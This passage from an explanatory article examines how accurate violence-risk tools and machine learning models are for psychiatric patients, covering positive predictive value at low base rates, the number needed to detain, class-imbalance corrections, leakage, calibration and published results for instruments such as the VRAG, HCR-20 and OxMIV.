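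Mossman still regards the detector as very accurate, and argues that the ratio of false alarms to correct ones is a poor index of accuracy because it depends on how many passengers are armed. That is a good reason to ignore the ratio when comparing two detectors, but the nurse has to act on a single flag, so the base rate of violence among her patients matters a great deal. Mossman also points out that a false alarm at an airport does a passenger very little harm. A false flag on a ward may harm the patient much more.

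The easiest way to raise specificity is to flag fewer patients, but this also misses more of the violent ones, so a hospital should not pursue specificity alone. It makes this trade-off when it chooses the threshold.

### One AUC, several PPVs

The AUC does not measure positive predictive value. For a tool that outputs only "flagged" or "not flagged", the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Each of the three imaginary tools below has an AUC of 0.80.

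| Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | PPV at a 5% base rate | PPV at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 62% | 2.6 | 12% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 4 | 17% | 3.9% |
| 62% | 98% | 31 | 62% | 24% |

At a base rate of 1%, the last tool's flags are correct more than nine times as often as the first tool's. The AUC doesn't distinguish the two tools because it gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity, which have very unequal effects on the positive predictive value at a low base rate.

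For a tool that produces a graded score, the AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including those that would flag half the non-violent patients on the ward. A hospital looking for a rare outcome will only use thresholds with a low false positive rate, and two tools with the same AUC can perform very differently at those thresholds. A buyer should therefore ask for the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital will use.

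### The number needed to detain

In *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, Buchanan gave a worked example of the number needed to detain, using a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.63 from a study of the VRAG.

At a base rate of 10%, 100 of 1,000 patients become violent, and the score flags 73 of them. It also flags 333 of the other 900. The PPV is therefore 73 out of 406, or 18%, and the number needed to detain is 5.6. Buchanan gives this number as five, though it is between five and six. If patients were detained at random, ten would have to be detained to include one who would become violent, so the score nearly halves the number.

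The odds give a quick way to redo the calculation:

number needed to detain = 1 + (odds against violence ÷ likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio here is 0.73 divided by 0.37, or just under 2. At a base rate of 1%, the odds against violence are 99 to 1, and the number needed to detain rises to about 51. Buchanan also used two real base rates. In an American community survey, 17% of the sample reported some violence in the previous year, which gives a number needed to detain of 3.5. More serious violence is rarer, so the number is higher. In a trial of antipsychotic drugs, 3.6% of patients attacked someone with a weapon or caused serious injury within six months, which gives 15.

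Buchanan then calculated how a more accurate score would change the number needed to detain. At the 3.6% base rate, increasing sensitivity by 20% lowers it only from 15 to 13. Increasing specificity by the same proportion, from 63% to about 76%, lowers it to 10. Both numbers are still far too high for a hospital to detain people on the score alone.

The measure counts violent patients, not violent acts, so a man who would have attacked ten people counts the same as one who would have pushed somebody once. It assumes that the hospital holds everyone for the whole prediction period and that nobody is violent while detained. It also leaves out the patients the tool missed, who in this example are 27% of those who become violent.

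PPV also depends on how long a period the prediction covers. When Mossman averaged the AUCs of published clinical predictions, he got 0.69 for three to seven days, 0.72 for one to six months and 0.67 for three to five years. These are much the same given their margins of error, though clinicians often feel safer predicting the next few days than the next few years. If a tool discriminates no better over a week than over a year, its PPV will be lower over the week because fewer patients are violent in a week. *Suicide risk assessment* models this effect for suicide in patients who have just left hospital, with about 77 false positives for each correct prediction over a year and 4,600 or more over a single day. The PPV for violence on wards would fall less steeply as the period shortens, because so much of that violence happens in the first days after admission.

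### Whether sensitivity and specificity stay fixed

All these calculations assume that a tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes. This assumption is often wrong, because a different base rate usually means a different mix of patients.

A hypothetical tool relies heavily on past violence, flagging 75% of patients with a history of violence and 10% of those without. Suppose that 20% of patients with a history become violent again, that 2% of the others become violent, and that within each group the tool flags those who will become violent at the same rate as those who won't. A community team and a secure unit both use the tool, and they differ only in the proportion of their patients who have a history of violence.

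| | Community team | Secure unit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a history of violence | 10% | 50% |
| Base rate | 3.8% | 11% |
| Sensitivity | 44% | 69% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 39% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| PPV | 10% | 18% |

The tool is the same in both settings, but its sensitivity is higher and its specificity lower on the secure unit, which is the pattern Singh warned about. If the unit had combined its own base rate with the community team's sensitivity and specificity, it would have calculated a PPV of 26%, when the actual figure was 18%. A community team that borrowed the secure unit's sensitivity and specificity would make the opposite mistake, calculating 6.5% when the actual figure was 10%.

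In the extreme case where every patient on the unit has a history of violence, the tool flags 75% of those who become violent and 75% of those who do not, so flagged patients are no more likely to become violent than unflagged ones. Buchanan describes this as Gordon's partialing error, in which a criminal record is a poor predictor among people who all have one.

The Swedish tool tested in the Berlin prison hospital seems to be a real example of this. The published PPVs and base rates imply that a flag multiplied the odds of violence by about nine in Sweden but only about four in Berlin. With the Swedish ratio, the PPV in Berlin would have been about 85% instead of 72%. The mix of patients may not fully explain the difference, because the two studies also defined violence differently.

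The formula is still useful for planning if the hospital enters ranges. If the hospital that estimated its base rate at between 3.5% and 9% used the nurse's software, which has a likelihood ratio of 3.5, its PPV would be between 11% and 26%. If the likelihood ratio might be between 2.5 and 4.5 for the hospital's own patients, the PPV range widens to between 8% and 31%. Only a local trial, in which staff record what happens to flagged patients, can narrow that range much.

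### How often "high risk" patients are violent

In published studies, "high risk" means very different things in different places, as expected if PPVs depend so much on local conditions. For *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, Singh and three colleagues gathered results for eight widely used instruments from 47 studies, covering 57 samples and 13,045 people. For 26 of those studies, they had to ask the researchers for figures because the published reports did not give the rate of violence in the high-risk group or the time at risk.

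In the median sample, 12.9% of the people rated high risk were violent per year of follow-up. The middle half of samples had rates between 6.5% and 19%, and the full range was 0% to 100%. Rates varied almost as much among samples assessed with the same instrument, from 6.5% to 75% for the VRAG and from 5% to 100% for the HCR-20. Chance accounted for little of this variation.

The most extreme yearly rates need some caution because the reviewers calculated them by dividing each group's rate by its length of follow-up and capping the result at 100%. One follow-up lasted less than a month. If 8% of a group were violent in 0.9 months, this method would give a yearly rate of 100%. Many of the samples also consisted of offenders, some of them adolescents, so a general psychiatric ward couldn't adopt the median as its own rate. The middle half of the samples, from 6.5% to 19%, is better evidence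 of real variation and still spans a threefold difference.

The base rate explained part of the variation, as expected from the formula. For each percentage-point increase in the rate of violence among people not rated high risk, the odds of violence in the high-risk group rose by 7%. If that rate were ten points higher in one place than in another, the odds for patients rated high risk would be roughly double. High-risk groups also had higher rates of violence when assessors used structured professional judgement than when they used actuarial scores. The reviewers thought the more likely explanation was that the cut-offs they had used for the actuarial scores included more people at moderate risk, not that judgement was better at identifying violent people.

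Singh and his colleagues asked whether clinicians who can't estimate the local base rate should use the category at all. That may be too strict for small decisions, since ratings can still rank patients sensibly for a nurse deciding whom to check first. But when a manual prints "high risk: 35%" beside a score, the 35% is the rate observed in one group of people in one place.

### Applying a group rate to one patient

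Even a well-measured local PPV describes a group, but the nurse has to assess one man, and courts have the same difficulty. In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) pointed out that assessors use actuarial instruments to make life-and-death decisions about individuals, and asked how precisely these instruments estimate one person's risk.

Their own answer was that the instruments hardly estimate it at all. They applied the Wilson formula, given earlier for the confidence interval around a base rate, to the nine score categories of the VRAG. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 offenders (35%) had been violent again, and the 95% interval for the group was 27% to 44%. They then replaced 116 with 1 in the formula, to represent one person, and the interval widened to between 3% and 91%. Because of intervals like that, they called the test results "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

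Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, showed that this calculation does not work. The Wilson formula uses the number of people in a sample and the number of them who were violent. With one person and a rate of 35%, the second number would have to be 0.35, which is impossible for a count of people. The formula also estimates the rate in the group whatever the sample size, and a smaller sample only makes that estimate less precise.

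They also distinguish two meanings of "his risk". An instrument gives an individualised risk, which is the rate among people who share the patient's score, whereas a truly individual risk would belong to him alone. Suppose everybody in one population has a 60% chance of being violent, while in another 60% of people are certain to be violent and the rest are certain not to be. Researchers who record one outcome per person will find that about 60% are violent in both populations, however many people they follow. Their data contain no information about how individual risks vary within a group, so a confidence interval for a truly individual risk is impossible to calculate, rather than very wide.

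A doctor can estimate a patient's risk of a seizure next month from repeated observations of that patient in past months. Something similar may be possible for the few inpatients who have dozens of violent incidents in a year, but not for a patient on his first admission.

The two imaginary populations also differ in how good prediction could become. A perfect tool is possible in principle for the second, but no tool could do better than 60% for the first, because the rest depends on chance. Buchanan similarly suggested that a different set of patients might offend if events could run again. Nobody knows how close psychiatric patients are to either extreme, so nobody can promise that more data will raise the PPV to a particular level.

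A group rate can still guide a decision about one person. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, illustrated this with two sisters who bet on whether the next penny drawn from a jar will come from the Denver mint. There are nine jars, and their numbers match those of the nine VRAG categories. The fifth jar has produced 41 Denver pennies in 116 draws. A sister who knows only these results can't tell which kind of penny will come next, but she can set a fair price of about 35 cents on a ticket that pays a dollar if it is from Denver.

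Refusing to use group rates would not remove the problem, because a psychiatrist who relies on experience is also reasoning from past patients. Livermore and colleagues warned lawyers in 1968 not to assume that individual prediction is fundamentally different from actuarial prediction. *Authors' reply*, a letter defending actuarial tools, argued that avoiding them would make decisions less accurate, leading to more harm to victims, more needless restriction of offenders, or both.

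The statistical argument against using group rates therefore fails, but the group may still be the wrong one for a particular patient. Mossman accepted that the same score can correspond to different rates in different places, and questioned whether an instrument's published rates are relevant to everyone who takes the test. Imrey and Dawid noted that two instruments may classify the same person differently, with no objective reason to prefer either. They also thought that everyday phrases such as "her risk" cause much of the confusion, because the number comes from data on other people. The nurse could avoid this confusion by writing in the notes that the software has flagged this patient, and that about one in six flagged patients on similar wards goes on to attack someone.

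## Checking how a model for a rare outcome was trained and tested

A hospital usually has to rely on the developers' figures for a tool's sensitivity and false positive rate. These figures may overstate the tool's accuracy, often because of mistakes. The hospital can catch most of these mistakes by reading the published paper carefully, asking the vendor a few questions and doing some arithmetic.

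Mistakes in training and testing these models are common. Kozhevnikova and colleagues searched nine databases up to September 2025 and found 38 studies describing 40 models, with about 2.4 million participants. They assessed each study with PROBAST, a checklist for bias in the choice of participants, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. They judged 31 studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of the analysis, and three to be at low risk. Only eight studies assessed calibration, and only three tested the finished model on people from another place or period (external validation). The abstract gives AUCs from 0.50 to 0.98, but the article's table lists AUCs from 0.63 to 0.99. The reviewers could not recommend any of the models for use.

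A high risk of bias means that readers can't rely on the published results, which are probably too favourable, though the model may still be useful. The sample is worth checking first because a problem there affects most of the other figures.

### 1. Compare the share of violent patients in the test with the share on the ward

Violent patients are scarce, so researchers often include as many as they can and add a similar number of non-violent patients. This is a reasonable way to study risk factors, but it inflates the PPV.

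Suppose a developer tests a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity on 1,000 violent and 1,000 non-violent patients. The tool flags 800 violent patients and 200 non-violent ones, so its PPV is 80%. In a hospital where 1% of patients become violent, the same tool has a PPV of only 3.9%, as in the earlier table. The developer's sensitivity, specificity and AUC may all be correct, because none of them depends on the proportion of violent patients in the test.

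Over-sampling in the training data causes a related error. A model that learns from a half-violent sample will give risks that suit a half-violent population. One formula corrects both the PPV and the predicted risks:

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of violence on the ward ÷ odds of violence in the sample)

"The sample" means the test data when correcting a PPV and the training data when correcting a predicted risk. In a balanced sample, the odds of the outcome are 1 to 1, so at a base rate of 1% the correction divides the stated odds by 99. A stated risk of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 4 to 99, a risk of 3.9%.

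| Risk shown by a model trained on balanced data | Corrected risk at a 5% base rate | Corrected risk at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 80% | 17% | 3.9% |
| 95% | 50% | 16% |

The correction works only if the developers chose patients at random within both the violent and the non-violent group. Some studies leave out the patients who are hardest to classify. *The impact of machine learning in predicting risk of violence* (Parmigiani, Barchielli and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 75 patients with schizophrenia that counted those with a physical aggression score of 3 or more as violent and those below 2 as non-violent. Patients who scored 2 fit neither definition. A hospital can't leave such patients out, so it should expect lower sensitivity and specificity than such a study reports, and no formula will correct for that.

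A high PPV can also come from a sample in which nearly everybody has the outcome. *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry* (Watts, de Azevedo Cardoso and colleagues, 2022) lists a model with a PPV of 97%, a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 84%. These figures imply that about 87% of the people in the test were positive cases. The model was distinguishing violent from sexual offences among forensic patients, so its PPV has no bearing on whether a patient on an ordinary ward will attack someone. Another listed model predicted forensic risk ratings as a stand-in for violence. Even if it works, it predicts only the assessor's rating, which may be wrong.

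### 2. Find out whether the developers balanced the training data

Even when the original sample has a realistic base rate, developers may change it before training. A model trained on data in which 5% of patients are violent will rarely give anyone a risk above 50%. If the developers keep 50% as the threshold, as much software does by default, the model flags almost nobody and appears to have failed. Many developers respond by "correcting the class imbalance", which means making the two groups equal in size. They have three common ways of doing so, shown here for 50 violent and 950 non-violent patients:

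- Random undersampling discards 900 of the non-violent patients, along with whatever the model could have learned from them.
- Random oversampling copies violent patients at random until there are 950 of them, so each appears 19 times on average.
- SMOTE, short for synthetic minority oversampling technique, invents 900 new violent patients.

SMOTE creates an artificial patient by taking a real violent patient, finding the five violent patients most similar to him, picking one of them, and choosing a random point between the two. Suppose the first man is 24 with two past assaults and the second is 34 with six. A point a quarter of the way from the first to the second gives an artificial patient aged 26½ with three past assaults. Those values are plausible, but if only the second man is under legal detention, the artificial patient may be recorded as one-quarter detained, which is impossible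 for a real patient.

All three methods raise the predicted risks, for the reason given in the first check. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed this in 2022 by simulating logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. Balancing made the models greatly overestimate risk and did not improve their AUC. It raised sensitivity, but so did lowering the threshold, which didn't distort the predicted risks.

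Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended this finding to machine learning in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They simulated 18 situations that differed in base rate (50%, 20% or 2%), number of predictors and sample size. In each, they generated 2,000 datasets and trained 30 kinds of model, combining six algorithms with four balancing methods or none. In every situation, the models without balancing were at least as well calibrated as those with it. The balanced models overestimated risk, and shifting all their predictions afterwards did not always fix their calibration. Two of the algorithms, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, undersample automatically, so a vendor who uses either has balanced the data even without a separate step.

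Balancing has similar effects in data from real patients. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models with and without balancing on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. None of the datasets concerned violence, but their base rates ranged from 1.9% to 35%. Balancing typically lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and usually made calibration worse. In one exception, undersampling raised the AUC for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, but made the predicted risks much less accurate.

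In their coronary disease data, one patient in nine had the disease, so the true odds were 1 to 8. After random oversampling, the predicted odds were about eight times too high, as the formula in the first check implies. Dividing every patient's odds by eight would largely repair that model. But when Andersen and colleagues applied SMOTE to an automated system for predicting undiagnosed diabetes, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.73. The formula can't reverse that drop, because rescaling every patient's odds doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

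The evidence so far therefore supports training on the original data and choosing a suitable threshold afterwards. Andersen and colleagues tested only full balancing, so milder balancing may do less harm, and they did not try every method of repair. If a vendor has balanced the data, the hospital should ask for a calibration plot from a group of patients with a natural base rate. This plot compares the predicted risks with the observed rates of violence.

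### 3. Judge accuracy, F1 and precision-recall figures against the base rate

Nine of the studies that Kozhevnikova and colleagues reviewed reported accuracy or an F1 score but no AUC. Meehl and Rosen pointed out in 1955 that a rule of flagging nobody can be more accurate than a useful tool. F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, so it also changes with the base rate. The nurse's software, with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity, has an F1 of 0.25 on her ward. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would have an F1 of 0.74 on a balanced test set.

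A precision-recall curve is more informative because it plots PPV against sensitivity at every threshold, so a buyer can see how many false alarms come with each level of detection. Developers often summarize the curve by the area under it. For a model that ranks patients at random, this area is about equal to the base rate, whereas the AUC is 0.5 whatever the base rate. Three results from Andersen and colleagues, all without balancing, show how much the two measures can differ.

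| Outcome predicted | Base rate | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care | 4.6% | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Survival of sepsis | 92.6% | 0.70 | 0.97 |

The sepsis model has the largest area under the precision-recall curve but the lowest AUC. Its precision-recall area is so large because the researchers counted survival as the positive outcome, and 93% of patients survived. A violence model could get an equally high figure by predicting which patients will not be violent, so it is worth checking which outcome the developers counted as positive.

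In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue against the advice, common in textbooks and papers, to use the precision-recall area instead of the AUC whenever the outcome is rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that gave this advice. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only sources that do not contain it.

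Their argument rests on two formulas. The averages are over the thresholds that would just flag each violent patient:

AUC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (false positive rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

Dividing by the share of patients flagged gives more weight to mistakes at the top of the ranking, where that share is small. Suppose the highest-ranked of 1,000 patients is non-violent and the second is violent. Swapping them raises the PPV at the violent patient's score from 50% to 100%. If the non-violent patient is instead ranked 500th and the violent patient 501st, with 40 violent patients ranked higher, swapping them raises that PPV only from 8.18% to 8.20%. Either swap raises the AUC by the same small amount.

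McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the AUC and the precision-recall area should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the outcome is. They recommend the AUC when missing a case is the worse error, and the precision-recall area when false positives have serious consequences and fairness between groups is not a concern. They worry that a group with more violence supplies most of the high scores, so developers who maximise the precision-recall area will mostly improve predictions for that group. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1% in two groups, choosing models by this area favoured the higher-rate group, and in the more realistic version it worsened the ranking within the lower-rate group. The effect was mild in four real datasets, where the groups' base rates were closer together. But among the Swedish patients described earlier, men had about five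 times women's rate of violent convictions, the same ratio as in the simulations.

This advice does not settle which area under the curve to use, because detaining a patient unnecessarily does serious harm and also raises questions of fairness. A hospital that acts on flags can avoid the choice by reading the PPV and sensitivity off the precision-recall curve at the threshold it intends to use. The curve has to come from patients with a base rate similar to the hospital's.

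### 4. Compare the Brier score with the score for giving everyone the average risk

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each patient's predicted risk and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the patient was violent and 0 if not. Zero is the best possible score, but when violence is rare, almost any model that predicts low risks gets a low score.

The right comparison is with a model that knows nothing about individuals and gives everyone the average risk. Its score is

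base rate × (1 − base rate)

Predicting the base rate for every patient gives a Brier score of 0.0475 when the base rate is 5% and 0.0099 when it is 1%. A model advertised with a Brier score of 0.05 for a ward with 5% violence is therefore slightly worse than this fixed guess. In the coronary disease data, the fixed guess scores 0.099. The model that Andersen and colleagues trained on the original data did modestly better, at 0.089. The SMOTE version scored 0.198, twice the fixed guess's score, even though both models had an AUC of 0.76.

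A Brier score means little without the base rate. One model in the Kozhevnikova review scored 0.17, which is better than predicting the base rate for everyone only if between 22% and 78% of the people in the test were violent.

Hoessly (2025) explains the limits of this comparison in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. If every patient's true risk is close to average, even perfect predictions will score about the same as the fixed guess, so such a score does not prove that the developers did a bad job. Chance can also raise or lower the score in a small test. Brier scores from different populations aren't comparable, because the score depends on the patients' true risks as well as on the predictions.

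A low Brier score doesn't show good calibration either. Raising a correct predicted risk by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score. Hoessly simulated a model for osteoporosis, which 7% of people had. Predictions that matched each person's true risk scored 0.054 on average. Adding ten points to each prediction raised the score to 0.064, still just below the 0.065 from predicting 7% for everyone. On a ward, the same error could give a patient with a 5% risk of violence a prediction of 15%. A calibration plot would reveal this error. Kozhevnikova and colleagues counted a Brier score as an assessment of calibration in one of their eight studies, so even that small number overstates how many studies assessed calibration.

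### 5. Count the violent patients for each predictor

A model trained on many predictors and few violent patients can fit patterns that are only coincidences. If three of the 20 violent patients in the data happen to be left-handed and take the same drug, a flexible algorithm may treat that combination as a sign of violence risk. This is called overfitting, and it makes a model predict much better on its training data than on new patients.

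A rough test is to divide the number of violent patients by the number of predictors the developers considered, including those they later dropped. Under PROBAST, complex methods need more than 20 violent patients per predictor, while 10 is usually acceptable for regression. Of the 40 models in the review, six had more than 20 and another five had more than 10. Twenty had fewer than 10, and the reviewers could not calculate the ratio for the other nine. In the most extreme case, researchers used 67 predictors with 26 violent patients.

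That model had an AUC of 0.91. Only one of the five models in the review with AUCs above 0.90 had more than 20 violent patients per predictor, and none of the five had a published calibration result. An AUC that high is therefore a reason to look more closely at the methods.

The rule is hard to apply to models that read clinical notes. Parmigiani and colleagues describe a Dutch model that used the 1,000 most frequent terms in the notes as predictors. By this rule, it would need data on more than 20,000 violent patients. Some algorithms limit overfitting by penalising complicated patterns and can work with fewer, so a low ratio of violent patients to predictors is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that a model has failed.

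Developers can also overfit while choosing predictors. For eight models, they first tested each candidate predictor separately against violence and kept the ones that seemed to matter. If they do this with all the patients and then test the model on some of them, the test is not independent, because those patients' data influenced the choice of predictors.

### 6. Check when somebody recorded each piece of information

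Leakage means that a model has information during testing that it would not have in real use. The most obvious example is a nursing note written after an assault. If a developer gives the model all the notes from an admission, it may learn that phrases such as "moved to seclusion" predict violence. It will then do very well on old records but fail on the ward, where it has to predict an assault before anyone writes such a note.

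In six of the 38 studies, Kozhevnikova and colleagues found a risk that predictors formed part of the definition of the outcome. In another five, it was unclear whether the assessors who decided which patients had been violent already knew the predictors. An assessor who has read that a patient has a long history of assaults may be more likely to classify an ambiguous incident as violent, which makes past assaults seem more predictive than they are.

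Dates alone may not be precise enough. Watts and colleagues list a Dutch model that used notes from the start of admission to predict incidents in the first 30 days. The design is sensible, but some attacks happen on the day of admission, so a note from that day could describe an attack that the model is supposed to predict. Developers can avoid this by fixing a time for each prediction, such as 9 am on the second day, and excluding notes written after that time and attacks that happened before it.

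Another kind of leakage is harder to spot. One study on the same list took its predictors from the records for the 24 hours before a violent incident, and its model was 92% accurate. Signs of agitation in those hours may be real warnings, but the researchers could pick the right 24 hours only because they knew when the incident had happened. A nurse would not know this in advance and would have to score every patient every day. Most of those days would not end in violence, so the base rate per day and the PPV would both be far lower than in the study.

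A buyer can ask which predictors contribute most to the score. If these include staff responses to violence, such as seclusion or emergency sedation, the vendor should show that staff recorded them before the prediction.

### 7. Make sure that no patient is in both the training and the test data

Most of the studies in the review used cross-validation. In the five-fold version, researchers divide the records into five parts, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. The result is reliable only if the test records played no part in building the model.

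Repeat admissions can make a model look more accurate than it is. In a Dutch study that Parmigiani and colleagues describe, 1,796 patients accounted for 2,521 admissions. If researchers randomly assign admissions to the five parts of the data used for training and testing, a patient with two admissions has an 80% chance of having them in different parts. The model can then learn details that identify the patient, such as an unusual diagnosis or a relative's name in the notes, and its prediction for the second admission may partly reflect what happened in the first. Researchers can prevent this by keeping all of a patient's admissions in the same part.

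Oversampling can cause the same problem in a more extreme form. If developers copy the violent patients before dividing the data, copies of the same patient will end up in both the training and test data. If they apply SMOTE before dividing the data, the test data may include artificial patients constructed partly from real ones in the training data. Andersen and colleagues avoided both problems by balancing only the training data. Researchers who report oversampling should say that they did the same.

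### 8. Look for a test in another place or period

Even well-conducted cross-validation measures only how a model performs on other patients from the same source. A new hospital will have different patients, staff and recording habits. In all three studies with external validation, the models had lower AUCs on the new data. In one study, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.69 for predictions over six months and from 0.78 to 0.68 over two years. In the other two, it fell from 0.98 to 0.91 and from 0.81 to 0.77.

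A fall in AUC from 0.85 to 0.69 greatly reduces the PPV. Suppose that scores in the violent and non-violent groups follow bell curves of equal width, that 5% of patients are violent, and that the hospital sets the threshold so that the false positive rate is 10%. With an AUC of 0.85, sensitivity is about 57% and the PPV is 23%. With an AUC of 0.69, sensitivity is about 28% and the PPV is 13%.

Models that use notes may be especially sensitive to a change of hospital, because staff at different hospitals use different words. Parmigiani and colleagues report on a Dutch study at two sites, in which researchers looked for terms whose link with violence generalised. These were "aggressive", "reacts" and "offered" for one site, and "verbal", "threatening" and "aggression" for the other.

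### Adapting a model to a new setting

If a model ranks new patients reasonably well but estimates their risks inaccurately, a hospital can recalibrate it instead of training a new one. Lamsma, Yu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Validation and recalibration of OxMIV in predicting violent behaviour* with the Oxford Mental Illness and Violence tool (OxMIV), which Fazel and colleagues built from Swedish registers. The method is the same for any model that estimates risk, including black-box models, although OxMIV isn't one.

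The researchers followed 637 Dutch patients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders for three years, and 59 of them (9.3%) physically assaulted someone. The tool predicts violent crime within one year, which is a different outcome over a shorter period. Its AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.89 in the Swedish validation, and it underestimated the patients' risk.

Recalibration uses the logarithm of the odds:

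new log odds = intercept + slope × old log odds

Changing only the intercept multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, like the base-rate correction in the first check. Changing the slope also moves the predicted risks further apart or closer together. Lamsma and colleagues tried both.

| Version of OxMIV | Threshold | Patients flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
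| Original | 5% | 73 | 25% | 90% | 21% |
| New intercept | 5% | 387 | 83% | 42% | 13% |
| New intercept | 20% | 76 | 27% | 90% | 21% |
| New intercept and slope | 5% | 553 | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| New intercept and slope | 10% | 182 | 47% | 73% | 15% |

The original tool with a 5% threshold and the version with a new intercept and a 20% threshold flag almost the same patients, because recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged. The AUC is therefore 0.67 in every row. Recalibration lets a clinician take a predicted risk of 12% more or less at face value, but it also requires reconsidering the threshold. If Dutch clinicians had kept the 5% threshold with the final version, they would have flagged 87% of their patients.

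Some of the published evidence on calibration is weaker than it looks. Lamsma and colleagues called the original tool's overall calibration adequate because it predicted 1.2 times as many violent patients as they observed, but they counted all 73 patients above the 5% threshold as predicted cases. The expected number is the sum of all the patients' predicted risks. By their method, the final version predicts 553 cases at the same threshold, more than nine times the number observed, although its calibration plot was better. The Brier scores add little support, since the original tool scored 0.09 and the recalibrated versions 0.08, while assigning every patient a risk of 9.3% would score 0.084.

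The recalibrated tool also needs testing on other patients, because Lamsma and colleagues recalibrated and assessed it on the same 637. They had no outcome for another 376 enrolled people, and some of the tool's predictors were missing or defined differently. They noted that a reliable validation may need at least 100 patients with the outcome, but they had 59. A hospital with a base rate of 5% would need records for about 2,000 patients to include 100 with the outcome, and another group of patients if it wanted to recalibrate the tool before testing it.

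## What existing tools and machine learning models achieve

Few published results let a hospital estimate how many of a tool's flags would be correct. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools for patients leaving secure hospitals. Only nine of the studies reported a sensitivity, specificity or predictive value. Most reported only an AUC. The pooled AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, with 0.69 for both the HCR-20 and the VRAG.

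Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a tool with an AUC of 0.69 and a false positive rate of 10% identifies about 28% of the patients who become violent. Around 4% of people discharged from secure hospitals commit a violent offence each year. Among 1,000 such people, the tool would flag 107, of whom 11 would commit a violent offence within the year, and it would miss another 29 who would also do so.

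The tools below come with enough figures to do better than that, though some of the tables need rebuilding from percentages.

### Two older tools with similar accuracy and very different PPVs

The most often quoted figures for the older instruments come from *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis in the BMJ of 73 samples with 24,847 people from 13 countries. Four of the instruments it covered, including the HCR-20 and the VRAG, aim to predict violence. When everyone rated at moderate or high risk was counted as flagged, these four had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 36%. Their median PPV was 41% and their median NPV was 91%.

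The PPV of 41% comes from samples in which violence was very common, with a median base rate of 32%. Some samples came from the criminal justice system and others from forensic hospitals, and follow-up averaged about four years across the whole meta-analysis. On a ward where 5% of patients become violent, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 654 of every 1,000 patients, and only 46 of those flagged (7%) would become violent.

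A tool that flags two-thirds of a ward does little to narrow down which patients are likely to be violent. The share is that high partly because the analysis combined the "moderate" and "high" risk groups. When Fazel, Singh and colleagues excluded the moderate group, specificity doubled to 72%, but a clinician can't exclude those patients.

A second tool from the same year had similar accuracy and a PPV of 1%. Singh, Grann and colleagues (2012), in *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia*, used Swedish registers to follow 13,806 patients who had left hospital at least twice with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Their screen gives one point each for male sex, any previous criminal conviction, young age (cut-off at 32), alcohol abuse and drug abuse. Patients with two or more points go on to a fuller assessment.

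The researchers built the screen using half of the patients, and 6,645 of these had a full year of follow-up. Courts convicted 47 of them of a violent offence in that year. The screen had flagged 4,286 patients, including 41 of the 47. Its sensitivity was therefore 87% and its specificity 36%, close to the figures in the meta-analysis. The PPV was 1% in this group and in each of the three groups kept aside for testing. The PPV in the meta-analysis was 41%, and nearly all of the difference comes from the base rates, which were 32% in the meta-analysis and 0.7% here.

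Requiring all five risk factors would not have helped much. Of the 221 patients who had all five, three (1.4%) had a violent conviction within a year. Over five years, the figure was 15 of 196 (8%).

The screen's NPV at one year was 99.7%, but clearing every patient without it would have been right 99.3% of the time. A fairer measure is that unflagged patients had about a quarter of the flagged patients' conviction rate. Singh and colleagues wanted to spare low-risk patients an assessment that can take several hours, and the screen spared 36% of patients while missing six of the 47 who offended. That trade-off may be good when a flag leads only to an interview, but it would be very bad if a flag led to detention.

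### Predicting violent convictions with OxMIV

Five years later, some of the same researchers had OxMIV, a much better tool for predicting the same kind of outcome. Fazel and colleagues built it with data on 58,771 Swedish patients with schizophrenia spectrum or bipolar disorder, and tested it on another 16,387 from randomly chosen regions whose data they hadn't used to build the model. OxMIV uses logistic regression, so a reader can see what each of its 16 predictors contributes.

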